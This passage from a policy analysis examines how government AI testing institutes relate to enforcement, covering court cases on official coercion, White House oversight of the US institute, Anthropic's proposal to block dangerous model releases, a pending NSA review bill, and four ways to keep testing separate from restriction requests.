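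The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the NRA's rights. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress its speech.

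The Court distinguished persuasion from a threat by looking at Vullo's power over the insurers, what she said to them and how they reacted. The NRA won, but in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for anyone else to challenge such pressure. Two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown the kind of injury needed to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and often used their own judgment, so the users couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

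*Vullo* would help a developer most if officials were punishing it for its opinions. Suppose an official privately told Amazon to stop reselling Anthropic's models because Amodei had criticized the president, and hinted that Amazon could have trouble with its federal contracts if it refused. That would closely resemble what the NRA alleged. The institute's lack of formal power wouldn't by itself defeat the developer's claim, since the Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books.

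The case would be much weaker if officials wanted to close a dangerous jailbreak. Their purpose would be to stop people from breaking into computers, and *Vullo* doesn't forbid harsh pressure for that purpose. A developer could argue that its model's answers are protected speech, but courts haven't settled that question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which challenged export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code but left the government room to regulate what the code does.

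Customers would probably face the problem that defeated the users in *Murthy*, which was proving that the government caused the restriction. When Legion LegalTech sued in June, it could point to an order. If Anthropic had limited Fable 5 after a phone call from the government, Legion would have had to show that the call was the cause, and Anthropic could have answered that it wanted to fix the jailbreak anyway. A convincing test result would make Legion's case even harder, because it would give Anthropic a good reason of its own to limit the model.

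A developer could sue without making a free-speech claim. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can overturn an agency's unlawful decisions, but usually only once they are final. Lutnick's letter probably met that requirement, while a phone call or a tester's email probably wouldn't. A developer could ask officials to put a request in writing, but a company worried about its federal contracts may not want to ask. This makes informal requests hard to challenge in court, and five senators asked the administration about such requests in August.

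### Whom the US institute answers to

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the news agency didn't name. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics fear the institute's findings will become less independent, while supporters hope the change will bring the institute more prominence and money.

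The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute. In a statement, it referred to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

The report is credible because the administration had given its own reasons for a similar change. A month earlier, a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI, according to CNA. The three officials due to move would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute.

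None of this shows that anyone has changed a finding. But in April the White House asked the institute's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Officials were also fighting over who should test models, and some were upset with Cairncross because they believed the June executive order had given the institute's work to a new group. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

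The change matters for restriction requests because it brings the tester closer to people with other kinds of power. White House staff could see a worrying result, call the developer and remind it of its federal contracts, all in one afternoon. They could misuse the results without altering them, by acting on findings about a company they disliked and ignoring similar findings about its rivals.

Outside experts disagree about the remedy. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to officials treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, and said they should explain such decisions publicly. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit,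 asked what government testing is for if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders to do the rest. One reasonable answer is that a developer can limit an outside evaluator's access or end its contract, though a developer with a voluntary agreement can do nearly the same to the institute.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

On June 10, two days before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He compares advanced models with airplanes and wants the law to require testing and give the government power to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it isn't safe enough. "Reversed" means the power would cover models already in service.

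Amodei says he hadn't asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have burdened companies without preventing any harm. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and report serious incidents. Amodei believes the risks are now clear, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at finding security flaws.

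He would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other risks worse. A third party would assess the model first. This could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. There would also be protection against political favoritism.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the essay that goes into more detail about released models. It offers several enforcement options without committing to one. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer skipped the required tests, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe as deployed, even with its safeguards on. The agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models. "In extreme cases" it could require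 the developer to limit a model already in service.

The framework also lists ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency. It might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and developers could challenge a restriction quickly in court.

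Under these limits, Amazon's report alone couldn't have led to a restriction, because it didn't assess the risk that Fable 5 posed with all its safeguards working. A jailbreak found by an institute wouldn't have been enough either. But Anthropic suggests that a government body could eventually do the independent evaluations. If the US institute did them, its findings could lead to a restriction, and testing and enforcement would be separate only if a different agency decided whether to go to court.

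Some critics accused Anthropic of bringing the June order on itself. Two days after the order, the blogger SE Gyges quoted the passage on blocking models and concluded in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (2026) that Anthropic "directly asked for this to happen". Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis which found that five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

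The order gave Anthropic little of what Amodei had asked for. No published third-party assessment preceded it, and Commerce used export law without clearly limiting the order to the four risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's proposals, had called for powers the government didn't yet have, so the company evidently didn't expect it to use existing law.

The critics have a better case that the company's warnings made the order easier to justify. A company that describes its models as tools of "national strategic consequence" should expect that officials may agree. But *Fable's Iron Curtain* argues that Amodei simply foresaw how governments would react, and that the decision came at least partly from a personality clash between him and members of the administration. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Amazon's report reached officials in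 the same week.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its own position or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Applying the same rules to all frontier developers, as Anthropic proposes, would stop rivals from gaining by being less careful. That would help Anthropic, but it would also remove one of the main reasons a company might refuse a justified restriction.

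### What others want

OpenAI has defended the US institute, emphasizing its capacity to test models. In June the company called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the institute's testing and its relationships with leading companies, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI also talked to officials about preserving the institute's power. A developer facing several security agencies has good reason to prefer one technical body it already knows.

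Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow model releases and hinder innovation, whoever ran it, but Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make testing compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access before releasing a model or deploying a substantially modified one. A company could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

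The bill would tie testing closely to enforcement because the agency that ran the tests would also write the conditions, although Commerce would write the regulations. The NSA would have 30 days for a review and could take 30 more, so if a new safeguard counted as a substantial modification, a developer might have to wait weeks to deploy a fix for a jailbreak. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

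The security researchers at AI Village accept that governments have the right to regulate AI companies. They want officials to have sound technical reasons and take input from people who work in AI and cybersecurity before taking away tools that defenders use. A testing institute could organize that consultation, but it would need permission to discuss its findings.

### Ways to keep testing apart from enforcement

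Four arrangements could reduce the conflict between the two jobs:

| Arrangement | Who seeks the restriction | Nearest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how officials use test results | Nobody, unless an exception applies | US aviation safety reports | Officials can't forget what they have learned |
| Separate office for requests | A named official outside the institute | None in AI | It adds a step and may still face political pressure |
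| Public recommendation and duty to reply | The institute | US accident investigations | The developer can refuse |
| Court enforcement | An agency, through a judge | Anthropic's framework | It needs a new law |

Aviation shows how limits on the later use of shared information can work. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize pilots, has promised not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA took over collecting the reports because many pilots didn't trust the FAA with them.

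An agreement between an institute and a developer could include the same promise, with an exception for immediate danger to life. The promise would be harder to keep in the US, where the institute's taskforce exists partly to pass findings to security agencies. It would need to bind those agencies too, or they could use the results in ways the institute had promised not to.

An agency can press for action without the power to order it, as the National Transportation Safety Board does when it investigates crashes and recommends changes. When the board sends a recommendation to the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, the department must reply within 90 days and explain what it will do. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI testers would ease developers' worry that a tester's report could later be used to prove they knew about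 a flaw.

A developer would need to reply within hours, and the institute would have to keep the details of the attack secret. With those changes, the idea would work well for restriction requests. The developer could still refuse, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, and the institute could publish them once the danger had passed.

A separate office for requests is probably the easiest of the four to set up, since it needs neither a new law nor the developer's consent. The institute would send its evidence to a named official outside the institute, who would decide whether to contact the developer and sign any request. The testers would answer technical questions and check the repair but wouldn't negotiate. In Britain, that official could work at the National Cyber Security Centre or in the AI minister's department. In the US, BIS would be a poor choice because it can issue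 orders, so any request from it would come across as a warning.

The rules could also depend on which version of the model the institute tested. If it broke the public version's safeguards, any skilled customer could have done the same, so the institute could pass the finding to the requesting office without betraying anyone's trust. Results from a version without safeguards would normally stay between the institute and the developer, because the developer took a risk by providing that version.

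The difficult case is when a model tested without safeguards turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected, while the public version still seems secure. A promise to keep the result private could leave officials unaware of a serious threat, so the developer and the institute would need an exception. The agreement should name the person who can invoke the exception and require them to tell the developer first.
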